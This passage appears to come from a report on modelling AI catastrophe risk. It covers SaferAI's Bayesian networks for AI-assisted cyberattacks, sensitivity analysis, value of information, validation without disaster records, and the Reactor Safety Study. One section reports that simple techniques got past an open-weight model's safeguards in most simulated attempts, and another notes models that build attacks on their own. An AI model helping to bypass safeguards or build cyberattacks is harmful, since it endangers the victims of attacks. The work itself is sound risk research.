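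The same problem may have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios. One remedy would be to ask how AI changes each factor relative to its baseline and apply the answer to the whole baseline distribution. If the answer were that AI doubles the number of attackers, the mean would then double as well.

### Dividing up the increase

Barrett et al. used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to calculate how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. An analyst switches the factors from their baseline values to their values with AI, one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the result. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of switching.

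The dollar amount attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors change. Doubling the probability of success adds $102 million to the ransomware baseline if it comes first, but $154 million if the number of attackers has already grown by half. Barrett et al. avoid this by using the logarithm of the risk, which turns the product into a sum. Each factor then contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one, regardless of order. To get percentages, they divide each contribution by the sum of the contributions' absolute values.

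Suppose AI had these invented effects, which together nearly triple the damage.

| Factor | Change | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | × 1.5 | 0.41 | 31% |
| Attempts per attacker | × 1.1 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Probability of success | × 2 | 0.69 | 53% |
| Damage per success | × 0.9 | −0.11 | −8% |

In the actual results, no factor was the main driver across all nine scenarios. A factor that mattered a lot in one could have almost no effect, or a negative one, in another. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, partly because the language models predicted that more attempts would draw more police attention. Five attack steps, including getting in and running malicious software, had more influence than the rest, but again without a consistent pattern. Some of the negative shares come from the narrow ranges described above, so they may mostly reflect how the estimators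 made their estimates rather than how attackers behave.

Barrett et al. hope that defenders will use such results to set priorities. The shares show where AI has changed an attack, but a defence might do more good elsewhere, because halving any factor in a product halves the total. Blocking a step that AI doesn't affect may still be the best response to AI-assisted attacks if companies can do it cheaply.

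### Nine networks, one AI

Within each scenario, the benchmark nodes link the attack steps, so a more capable AI can raise several probabilities at once. The nine networks are not linked to one another. An analyst could still add their expected damages without knowing how the damages are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on each other.

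Treating the nine networks as independent can understate the chance of a very bad year. Suppose that each of nine attacks causes $1 billion of damage a year if C is true and $0.1 billion if it is false. The expected total is about $2.5 billion whether all nine attacks depend on the same C or each has its own independent version. But the chance that the total exceeds $5 billion is 20% with a shared C and only 2% with independent ones. Setting the same benchmark scores in every network would remove one source of this error. Drawing each run's numbers for all nine scenarios from the same simulated expert would reduce another, because an expert who overestimates AI in one scenario probably does so in the others.

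Adding the expected values also requires counting each loss only once. The network for stolen passwords includes an estimate of the damage when buyers later use them for ransomware. A tenth network for ransomware attacks that begin with purchased passwords would count those losses again. Barrett et al. suggest chaining such networks, so that the passwords stolen in one become an input to the ransomware attack in the next. They often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate, and they warn that the nine networks together therefore don't give total cyber risk. Murray and colleagues, who set out the general method, don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up through cascades over time.

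The factors in each network are independent, apart from the dependence introduced by the benchmark nodes and the use of one expert per run, so Roger's objection that better odds attract attackers applies here. The networks also keep defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

Events in 2026 made that last assumption harder to defend. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This defensive work would not change the result of a network without defence nodes. Its effect on the ransomware scenario is uncertain, because those attackers rely on companies that are slow to install fixes. Publishing more fixes could even help the attackers for a while.

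### Access to the AI

The networks assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI's capabilities. Barrett et al. propose adding a factor for the probability that attackers can get past its safeguards. That factor should apply only to the part of the risk that AI adds. If unrestricted AI would triple the damage and attackers have a 20% chance of getting access, multiplying the whole estimate by 0.2 gives 0.6 times the baseline, as if the safeguards had also stopped criminals who never used AI. The correct figure is

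0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 times the baseline.

The assumption of full access is fairly realistic for models whose weights anyone can download. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that developers can't monitor or ban users once the weights are public. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build working attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an outside test of both companies' models would be more convincing.

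These newer models also make the late-2025 setting out of date. In the scenario for a major power utility, the language models estimated that AI would give attackers little help because it could not yet assist much with sophisticated attacks. That was reasonable for the AI available then, but Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can both build such attacks without human help. SaferAI published a risk evaluation of the earlier GLM-5.2 in August 2026. In the September workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in risk modelling will depend partly on independent evaluation and on institutions able to keep risk models up to date.

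Some new scores are hard to enter into the networks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barrett et al. considered CyberGym but didn't select it, so their networks have no node for this result. An analyst would need to obtain the model's results on Cybench and BountyBench, or ask experts new questions about CyberGym. If the networks had a shared capability node like C, with each benchmark as its child, the analyst would only need to estimate how likely such a score is at each level of capability, and could keep the experts' answers about the attacks themselves.

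## Changing the inputs to see what the answer depends on

SaferAI's networks depend on estimates that experts disputed or that language models supplied, and the seven numbers in the example network are invented. Nobody can check most such numbers directly, but a modeller can change them and see how much the answer changes. This is called a sensitivity analysis, and each change to the inputs is a perturbation. The analysis shows which estimates deserve more work, though an answer that hardly changes can still be wrong.

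### One input at a time

In the example network, the probability of at least one disaster (H) is 14.5% if the capability (C) exists and about 1.1% if it doesn't, so

P(H) = 0.011 + 0.134 × P(C).

Doubling P(C) from 20% to 40% raises P(H) from 3.8% to 6.5%. A tenfold increase in P(B | not C), the chance of a loss-of-control disaster without the capability, from 0.1% to 1% raises P(H) only to 4.5%.

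When no evidence has been entered, any output plotted against any single input is a straight line. The product rule takes one entry from each table, so the probability of a complete description contains a given input x at most once, either as x or as 1 − x. An output is a sum of these probabilities, so it can't contain x² or any higher power.

The modeller has to decide how large to make each change. Adding one percentage point to P(B | C) raises it from 5% to 6%, which few experts would dispute. Adding one point to P(B | not C) raises it from 0.1% to 1.1%, an 11-fold increase, and subtracting one would make it negative. For rare events it is better to multiply or divide the odds by a factor such as three or ten. The odds of a small probability are almost equal to the probability itself, so the probability changes by nearly the same factor. It also always stays between 0% and 100%.

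| Input | Current value | P(H) if its odds are a third as high | P(H) if its odds are three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 20% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| P(A given C) | 10% | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| P(A given not C) | 1% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| P(B given C) | 5% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| P(B given not C) | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.9% |

The ranking of the inputs depends on which outcome is being estimated. P(A | not C) and P(B | C) have the same effect on the chance of at least one disaster. But tripling the odds of P(B | C) raises the chance of both disasters from 0.10% to 0.27%, while tripling the odds of P(A | not C) leaves it at 0.10%.

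How much the answer could change with an input also depends on how well the modeller knows that input. Suppose tests of current AI systems settle the odds of C to within a factor of three, while experts disagree about P(B | C) by a factor of ten in either direction. P(H) then ranges from 2.1% to 6.8% as P(C) varies, and from 3.0% to 9.1% as P(B | C) varies. In this case, research on loss of control would narrow the answer more than research on the capability.

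Raising the probability of one state in a two-state node automatically lowers the other, but with three or more states the modeller has to choose how to lower the rest. The usual rule, which *The YODO algorithm* (2023) calls proportional covariation, keeps the other probabilities in the same ratio. Earlier, we split C into no capability (80%), moderate (15%) and high (5%). If the high state rises to 10%, the other two must share 90% instead of 95%, so they fall to 75.8% and 14.2%. This also raises the chance that the capability exists from 20% to 24%. A modeller who only meant that the capability, if it exists, is more likely to be high would instead take all five points from the moderate state.

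### Why a posterior can move sharply

Once someone enters evidence, the straight line becomes a curve. The probability that the capability exists, given that a disaster has happened, is P(C and H) divided by P(H):

P(C | H) = 0.145 × P(C) / [0.011 + 0.134 × P(C)].

The top and the bottom are each linear in P(C). Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, proved that every posterior has this form in any single input x:

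(px + q) / (rx + s).

Dividing all four constants by one of them leaves at most three unknowns. An analyst can therefore compute the output for a few values of x and solve for the whole curve, as van der Gaag and Renooij explain in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2001).

Such a curve can be very steep where the bottom of the fraction is small. If x is P(A | not C), the chance of a cyber disaster without the capability, then

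P(C | H) = 0.029 / (0.0298 + 0.799x).

Raising x, the probability of a disaster without the capability, from 1% to 3% lowers the posterior from 77% to 54%. Raising P(A | C) by the same two points, from 10% to 12%, raises it only from 77% to 79%. A disaster is strong evidence of the capability only because disasters are so rare without it, so a small error in x has a large effect.

In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche (2002) tested software that searches for a network's influential inputs. One of their networks concerns a fire alarm. When someone reports people leaving the building but nobody has seen smoke, the network gives a 50% chance that someone tampered with the alarm. Chan and Darwiche thought this should be at least 65%, and the software found two changes, either of which would be enough: raising the prior for tampering from 2% to 3.6%, or lowering the chance of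 a false report from 1% to 0.47%. No change to the tables for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving, however large, would have raised it to 65%.

### When errors in the numbers matter

The best-known evidence that rough probabilities are good enough comes from medicine. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, added random noise to the logarithm of the odds in three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. At the lowest noise level, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, enough to turn 1% into 0.1% or 9%. At the highest level, the factor was 1,000.

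Henrion and colleagues added noise separately to three parts of their diagnostic networks: the priors, the strengths of the links between diseases and symptoms, and the leaks, which cover causes missing from the network. They compared the resulting 270 noisy networks with the three original networks in 291,200 runs on simulated patients. With all the test results available, the original networks gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 97.8%. Noise reduced performance surprisingly little. Noise in the links reduced it most, while noise in the priors and leaks caused a sharp decline only at the highest noise level. Henrion and colleagues concluded that getting the diseases, symptoms and connections right matters much more than precise probabilities.

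They gave two main explanations. Their measure averaged over many patients, so overestimates for some partly cancelled out underestimates for others. And the correct posteriors were often close to 0 or 100%, where noise changes them little.

A theorem by Chan and Darwiche makes the second explanation precise. If a modeller multiplies the odds of one input of a yes/no node by k, the odds of any output rise or fall by a factor of at most k, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Tripling the odds can therefore lower a 99% posterior to no less than 97%, but it could move a 50% posterior as far as 25% or 75%. To guarantee that a 90% posterior stays within five percentage points, the input's odds must change by no more than a factor of about 1.6. For a 60% posterior, the limit is about 1.2.

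This reassurance doesn't extend to rare disasters. If the probability of a disaster rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected damage is ten times as high, but the network would still count as robust under a test like the medical one because the probability has moved by less than one percentage point.

Noise also raises the mean of a small probability. Applying the lowest level of medical noise to a probability of 0.1% leaves the median at 0.1% but raises the mean to about 1%, because the probability has much more room to rise than to fall. If P(B | not C) is this uncertain, the mean of P(H) is 4.5%, the same as if the modeller had raised that input tenfold.

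In diagnosis, later test results can outweigh a bad prior, but there is much less evidence to correct one in a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Henrion and colleagues warned that networks used for prediction might be more sensitive to errors in their inputs. They had added noise to each input independently, so they also called for tests with the systematic biases that psychologists find in human judgment. If all the experts share an exaggerated view of AI, for example, their errors will all be in the same direction.

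### Changing many inputs together

Testing inputs one at a time can miss such shared errors. In the table above, P(H) stays between 2.1% and 6.8% when any single input changes. Dividing the odds of all five inputs by three lowers P(H) to 0.7%, and multiplying them all by three raises it to 17%. This is more than the 13% obtained by adding the five separate increases to the original 3.8%, because a more likely capability and more dangerous consequences each increase the effect of the other. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) explains that when several inputs vary together, the output is a multilinear function, which contains products of different inputs, and a posterior is a ratio of two such functions.

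Finding changes that produce a desired answer also becomes harder, since many combinations will work. Chan and Darwiche, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, extended their method to find the combination that disturbs the network's existing probabilities least. This can help when an expert rejects an output but doesn't know which table is wrong.

The modeller can give each input a probability distribution instead of choosing a few values, then draw a value for every input, calculate P(H), and repeat this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent, the average P(H) is the same as the P(H) the network gives when every input equals its mean. The simulation is still useful because it shows how far P(H) might move if people learned more.

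Borgonovo indices measure how much of that spread each input accounts for. The analyst fixes one input at a possible value, recalculates the distribution of the output, and measures how much of its probability has moved. Averaging this over the input's possible values gives an index between 0, for no influence, and 1. Suppose P(H) is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and learning one input's value always narrows this range to either the lower or the upper half. Half of the probability has then moved, so the index is 0.5. Unlike a comparison of averages, the index detects inputs that mainly affect extreme values. But it doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk, and unlike the Shapley values in SaferAI's study, it doesn't divide a change in risk among its causes.

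### When the mean and the median disagree

Another entry for the Future Fund's forecasting prize used simulation to argue that AI is probably less dangerous than most people in the field believe. Its data came from a survey of 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, who estimated the probability of steps based on Carlsmith's six premises. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The simulation instead multiplied a random respondent's answer for each step, and repeated this 5,000 times.

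About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, which is close to the median when the results are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary mean was 9.6%. Because the answers are multiplied, one low answer produces a low result that no high answer can offset. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% would not change the product.

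The distribution is informative, but 1.6% is the wrong figure for a decision about the overall risk. Suppose P(H) is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The ordinary mean is about 5%, so we should expect about 50 disasters in 1,000 such situations. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, or ten disasters, so an insurer who used it to set premiums would charge too little to cover its losses.

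Mixing answers from different people also lowered the result. It gave a mean of 9.6%, compared with 17.3% when each respondent's six answers stayed together, and a geometric mean of 1.6%, compared with 2.3%. SaferAI avoided this mixing by using one expert's numbers in each run.

The 1.6% was sensitive to a few answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step raised it to about 7%. Dropping them isn't necessarily an improvement, because some low answers might have come from people with good reasons for optimism. But a figure that quadruples when the extremes are removed is a poor summary of what the group believed.

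### Narrow intervals that come from the inputs

A risk assessment published in June 2026 gave a much more precise estimate, putting the probability of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It used a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree for the causes of an event to an event tree for its consequences. For each of six threats, it multiplied the threat's probability by the chances that two or three safeguards would fail, then added the six results.

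The interval is narrow partly because the input ranges were narrow. Most safeguards had a range of ten percentage points either side of a central value, such as 50% to 70% for the chance that containment of a self-improving AI fails. According to the assessment's own notes, many of these ranges were inferred from publications that did not give them. Another reader of the same literature could easily have chosen ranges twice as wide.

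The simulation also drew every value independently, so high values for some inputs tended to cancel out low values for others. But the same alignment techniques appear as a safeguard against three of the threats, and if they work badly against one, they will probably work badly against the others. If every input moved together, the published ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%. The assessment's own sensitivity test shows part of this effect. Setting only the six threat probabilities to their lowest values gave 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gave 17.9%, both well outside the reported interval.

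1,000 simulation runs are already enough to show what these inputs imply, so running more would not help. The 90% interval, from 11.3% to 14.4%, describes how much the model's answer varies under its assumptions. It doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that a better-informed analyst's estimate would fall in that range.

### What is worth finding out

An uncertain input is worth investigating if the result could change what someone does. Suppose that a disaster would cost $100 billion, and that a government could halve its probability by spending $2 billion. The spending pays for itself only if P(H) is above 4%. At 3.8%, it is not quite worthwhile, but raising P(C) from 20% to 22% would reverse the decision. P(B | not C) would have to rise almost fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.38%, to reverse it.

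If the government could find out in advance whether the capability will exist, it could spend the money only when needed. There is a 20% chance that the answer is yes. The measure would then prevent an expected $7.25 billion of damage at a cost of $2 billion, for a net gain of $5.25 billion. The value of this information is

0.2 × $5.25 billion = $1.05 billion.

This is the most the government should pay for a perfect answer about C. The benchmark (E) gives an imperfect answer. It has a 42% chance of a high result, which would raise P(H) to 6.8% and make the measure worth a net $1.42 billion. After a low result, the government would still not fund the measure. Running the benchmark is therefore worth about $0.6 billion, more than half the value of a perfect answer.

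An influential input can also have no value of this kind. If the measure cost only $0.1 billion, it would be worth buying even without the capability, because it would still prevent an expected $0.55 billion of damage. Learning about C could therefore not change the decision, even though C has the largest effect on P(H) in the earlier table.

These calculations require a figure for the damage and a measure whose effect is known. They also assume that the government can wait for the answer. If a safeguard takes five years to build, a test that detects the capability a month before it becomes widely available is worth much less.

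### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Every method so far produces a probability, even if it is only an average over uncertain inputs. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability is often the wrong way to describe the chance of an AI catastrophe. A single number combines randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes is ignorance.

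Suppose someone has seen three of a die's six faces, and one has a star while two are blank. They know only that at least one of the six faces has a star and at least two don't, though the probability of rolling a star seems to be one in three based on the visible faces. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the branch of mathematics that Lohn recommends, the Belief in a star is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6. The Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, which is 4/6.

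A 25% probability of catastrophe could likewise describe different states of knowledge. One expert might have 25% of the weight of evidence in favour and 75% against. Another might have 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. Ignoring the unknown part gives 25% for both, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. Two groups with probabilities of 0.1% and 25% could even have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how much of the weight is against it and how much is unknown.

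A defender of probability could reply that a distribution already captures part of this distinction, since it shows how many observations an estimate is equivalent to. Lohn accepts that distributions are better than single numbers, but objects that using them means assuming a shape that analysts can rarely justify.

The alternative also requires choices that are hard to justify. For example, Lohn uses several methods to combine the views of two hypothetical independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen.

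| What the rest of each expert's view means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

When the experts contradict each other, Dempster's rule removes the contradiction and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance. Both rules assume independent evidence, so they would count the same articles twice if both experts had read them. Lohn calls the differing and sometimes paradoxical results an important shortcoming. He adds that experts may have as much trouble estimating Belief as probability. The brief advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Those two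 questions would be useful in any elicitation, whatever mathematics the analyst uses afterwards.

A credal network applies a similar idea to a whole Bayesian network. It keeps the nodes and arrows but allows each table entry to be a range. The output is then also a range, from the lowest to the highest value that any combination of permitted entries can produce. If the odds of each of the five inputs in the example can vary from a third to three times their current value, P(H) lies between 0.7% and 17%, however the errors in the inputs are related.

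Posterior ranges can be so wide that they are almost useless. With the same input ranges, P(C) lies between 8% and 43% before a disaster and between 12% and 99% after one. The disaster raises the probability of the capability under every permitted set of numbers, but the strength of the evidence varies so much between sets that the range becomes wider.

The range from 0.7% to 17% makes it harder for the government to decide whether to spend the $2 billion, because it includes the 4% at which the measure pays for itself. The government should spend if it plans for the worst case, but not if it acts only when the benefit is certain to exceed the cost. It could also minimise its greatest possible regret. Spending would waste about $1.6 billion if P(H) is 0.7%, while not spending would forgo about $6.5 billion if P(H) is 17%, so it should spend under this rule.

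Each rule needs its own justification. Worst-case planning gives ignorance enormous weight. If the Plausibility of a disaster were 100%, it would justify paying up to $50 billion for the same measure. The rule that requires certainty favours inaction whenever knowledge is poor. Whatever the government does, it acts as if P(H) were either above or below 4%, so supporters of ordinary probability prefer to state a number openly.

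Still, a range can show that the evidence alone doesn't settle the decision. A modeller can report both the 3.8%, for decisions that need a single figure, and the range, to show how much of the answer depends on judgment. If the whole range falls on one side of 4%, neither the choice of rule nor the exact probability affects the decision.

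## Validating a network when the disaster has not happened

Sensitivity analysis shows how much an answer depends on its inputs, but not whether the inputs are right. Validation means testing whether a network's structure, numbers and outputs are good enough for a stated use. Actuaries can check a flood risk model against flood records, but no such record exists for AI disasters. Jackson and colleagues observe in their workshop paper that waiting for such a record would defeat the purpose of the model.

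### How little a quiet record shows

Suppose one network puts the annual risk of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 3%, and we start with no preference between them. A year without a disaster has a probability of 99% under the first network and 97% under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02. To prefer the first network at odds of 20 to 1, we need n quiet years, where

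(0.99 / 0.97)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.97) ≈ 147.

Even if the annual risk is exactly 1%, the chance of going 147 years without a disaster is only 23%. A single disaster would cancel out the evidence from about 54 quiet years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which few people expect of AI.

It would take 147 quiet years at one company to provide as much evidence about whether the yearly risk is 1% or 3% as one quiet year at 147 companies that each face the same independent risk. A modeller who wants an answer soon therefore has to test the parts of the network that concern frequent events, or look for faults that can be found without waiting for an event.

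### Seven kinds of validity

Experts often validate a network by confirming that they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, consider this necessary but not sufficient. They were working with customs service experts on a network for how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. For better tests, they adopted seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, the field of measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

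In their cyber paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest adapting these tests to AI risk and give examples for all except convergent and discriminant validity. The last column of the table shows what failure could look like in a network for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

| Validity | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit what the field already knows? | Its sequence of attack steps contradicts established threat models, and the modeller can't say why |
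| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Security specialists who did not help to build it don't recognise the attack |
| Content | Does it include everything relevant and nothing else? | It has no node for deceiving employees |
| Concurrent | Does it agree with other current measures or models? | It rates a company as hard to enter, but hired testers get in within a day |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Its chance that a victim pays a ransom is five times an insurer's figure, for no stated reason |
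| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | Its tables for state espionage and amateur fraud contain the same numbers |
| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system does? | Events it gives a 10% chance happen half the time |

Pitchforth and Mengersen apply most of these tests separately to the arrows, the states and the probabilities before examining the behaviour of the whole network. This makes some faults easy to find. For example, a node with the states "more than twelve people" and "fewer than twelve people" fails the content test because it leaves out exactly twelve. Testing extreme conditions also helps. If no passengers arrive, the airport network should give a 100% probability that none are processed, and a cyber network with no attackers should predict no damage from attacks.

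Pitchforth and Mengersen regard face validity as the weakest kind, particularly when the experts who supplied the numbers also check them, a problem psychometricians call criterion contamination. They recommend reserving some experts as reviewers. Those reviewers could also take a kind of Turing test, in which they see several versions of a network and try to pick out the genuine one. SaferAI ran a similar test on a reviewer, using altered baseline probabilities.

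Together the tests accumulate evidence about a network's validity, but few of them give a clear pass or fail. A network could also do well on the first six by reproducing what the field believes, including its errors. Where there are no data, Pitchforth and Mengersen allow even predictive validity to be tested against a hypothetical model, which amounts to comparing two opinions.

For AI, Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted the two hacking campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025. This is closer to a real test, but two events are too few to show much about a network's accuracy. A network that gave one of the campaigns a 10% chance, for example, could still be accurate even though the campaign happened.

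### Testing one part at a time

Partial validation tests individual components when nobody can test the whole network. The workshop paper suggests comparing a network's estimates with the results of randomised trials before adding those results to the network. The comparison has to come first because, once a result has been added, the network's estimate will match it even if the original estimate was poor.

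Suppose a network gives novices with AI a 40% chance of completing one step of an attack, but only 25 out of 100 succeed in a trial. If the estimate were correct, 25 or fewer would succeed only about 0.1% of the time, so the modeller should reconsider it. Two successes out of ten would be weaker evidence against the estimate, despite the lower success rate, because two or fewer would succeed 17% of the time even if the estimate were correct. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI did far worse than experts had forecast, which shows that estimates can fail such a test badly.

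Past losses allow a broader check, called a backtest. The modeller uses only information from before a certain date, predicts the losses for the following years, and compares them with the actual losses. SaferAI had not yet done this with incident data when it published its nine cyber networks, but it described backtesting as essential.

A backtest needs a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. SaferAI's 90% range for ransomware damage to smaller companies ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, so recorded losses of $20 million and $1 billion would both fall inside it. If damage estimates from different sources also vary widely, a modeller could probably find one that fits, so it helps to choose the source before running the test. It is also hard to keep knowledge of later events out of the forecast, because human experts remember the big attacks and the training data of a language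 model built after them probably includes reports of them.

Old losses also provide little evidence about AI's contribution. Like the quiet years discussed earlier, records from before capable AI existed can be used to test only one row of the probability table for a cyber disaster (A), the row in which the capability (C) is false. That row contributes only 0.8 percentage points of the example network's 2.8% probability of A.

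### Scoring forecasts of frequent events

Precursors, such as serious intrusions that cause limited damage, fall between single attack steps and disasters. If a network forecasts enough of them, the modeller can score it. The Brier score, covered in the earlier discussion of forecasting records, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both scores, and forecasters expect to do best on either by stating the probabilities they believe.

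Suppose that 30% of companies in some industry suffer a serious intrusion each year. One network forecasts 30% for each company and the other 15%. On average, the first gets a Brier score of 0.210 and a log score of 0.611, against 0.233 and 0.683 for the second. Multiplying the 0.072 gap in log score by the number of independent forecasts gives the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the networks. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, we can expect the evidence to favor the first network by 20 to 1 after about 42 companies, which might take a single year.

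The Brier and log scores differ sharply in how they penalize small probabilities. If an event happens after one network gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The log score is therefore better suited to a network meant to warn of unlikely events. But one surprise can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, and a forecast of zero for something that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Either score also needs to be compared with a simple baseline, such as last year's frequency, because anyone can get a good Brier score on rare events by always forecasting a low probability.

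Good scores on intrusion forecasts don't validate a network's disaster forecast. Suppose that, if C is true, every cyber disaster begins with a serious intrusion into a power grid, and two networks both put the chance of such an intrusion at 50%. One network puts the chance that an intrusion becomes a disaster at 20%, which yields the 10% in A's table. The other puts it at 2%, which yields 1%. The two networks will always get identical scores on intrusions, although their disaster forecasts differ tenfold.

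The outcomes of intrusions provide some evidence. If fifteen intrusions all ended without a disaster, that would favour a network that puts the chance of disaster after an intrusion at 2% over one that puts it at 20%, by about 20 to 1. Favouring 0.1% over 1% as strongly would take about 330 such intrusions. The intrusions would also have to resemble the dangerous ones. Criminals who want a ransom have a reason to keep their victim in business, so their restraint is weak evidence about attackers who want to cause a blackout.

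### Stable rankings and models that agree

Some questions don't require an accurate probability. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of a network's variables or possible safeguards stays the same when the experts' numbers change. In the example network, we can compare three measures that each halve one probability, then repeat the comparison with the odds of all five inputs divided or multiplied by three. The last three columns show how many percentage points each measure takes off P(H), the probability of at least one disaster.

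| Inputs | P(H) | Halve P(C) | Halve P(A given C) | Halve P(B given C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odds divided by three | 0.7% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| As stated | 3.8% | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| All odds multiplied by three | 17% | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

P(H) varies by a factor of more than 20, but the measures rank in the same order in every row. If they cost the same and a government could afford only one, it could choose without knowing which row was right. It still wouldn't know whether that measure was worth the money or whether the risk was above a legal limit. For this reason, the workshop paper treats setting limits as a more demanding use of the network than choosing between safeguards.

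However, all three rows use the same arrows. Without an arrow from A to B, no change to the numbers could show that cyber defence also prevents some loss-of-control disasters (B).

Networks built separately can expose such an omission, which is one reason the workshop's participants favoured having several. To combine their forecasts, the paper points to Bayesian model averaging. Each model gets a weight proportional to

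its prior weight × the probability it gave to what then happened.

Jackson and colleagues report that in weather forecasting this method has given well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted models. Weather forecasters find out every day which models did well. For AI disasters, if two models started with equal weights and one put the annual risk at 1% and the other at 3%, ten years without a disaster would shift their weights only to 55% and 45%. The average would then depend mostly on the weights the analyst chose at the start.

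An analyst might use precursor scores to set the weights instead. After the 42 companies above, the better network would have about 95% of the weight. If it put P(H) at 3.8% and the other network put it at 17%, the weighted average would be 4.4%. But the 95% weight would be based on forecasts of intrusions, and the better network's estimate of how intrusions lead to disasters might be no more accurate than the other's.

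Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they have the same sources. Two teams that question the same experts, use the same two benchmarks and read the same incident reports will probably make the same mistakes. If the errors of five models have a correlation of 0.8, the models are worth about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for dependent sources given earlier. Each team could use different experts and data, but there may not be enough of either. Where experts are scarce, Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest using different people for different parts of a network, or asking experts to criticise their own answers as a rival would.

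Disagreement between teams is often more useful than agreement. If two teams agree on every attack step but not on the total risk, they know to look for the cause in how they connect the steps.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had not yet happened. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, it claimed in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Critics in Congress doubted this, and in 1977 the Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

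The group praised the study's general method, which combined fault trees and event trees, but found that the executive summary described the contents poorly and made reactor risks look better than the study warranted. The study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms of the draft, and reviewers struggled to follow the unclear text. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated their margins of error, partly because the data were thin and partly because the analysts could not quantify failures with a common cause.

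In January 1979 the Commission accepted these findings. Its chairman told Congress that it had withdrawn any endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not to estimate absolute probabilities of failure without adequate data. They also had to check which past licensing decisions had relied on the study, and send out future copies only with the review attached.

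Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The study had found that seemingly minor failures like these contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had focused on. The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of dangers, which the Commission had allowed its staff to keep using. It was much weaker evidence about whether the overall probability was right, because one accident is compatible with a wide range of rates. Probabilistic assessment has since become a foundation of nuclear safety regulation.

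### The bioterrorism model

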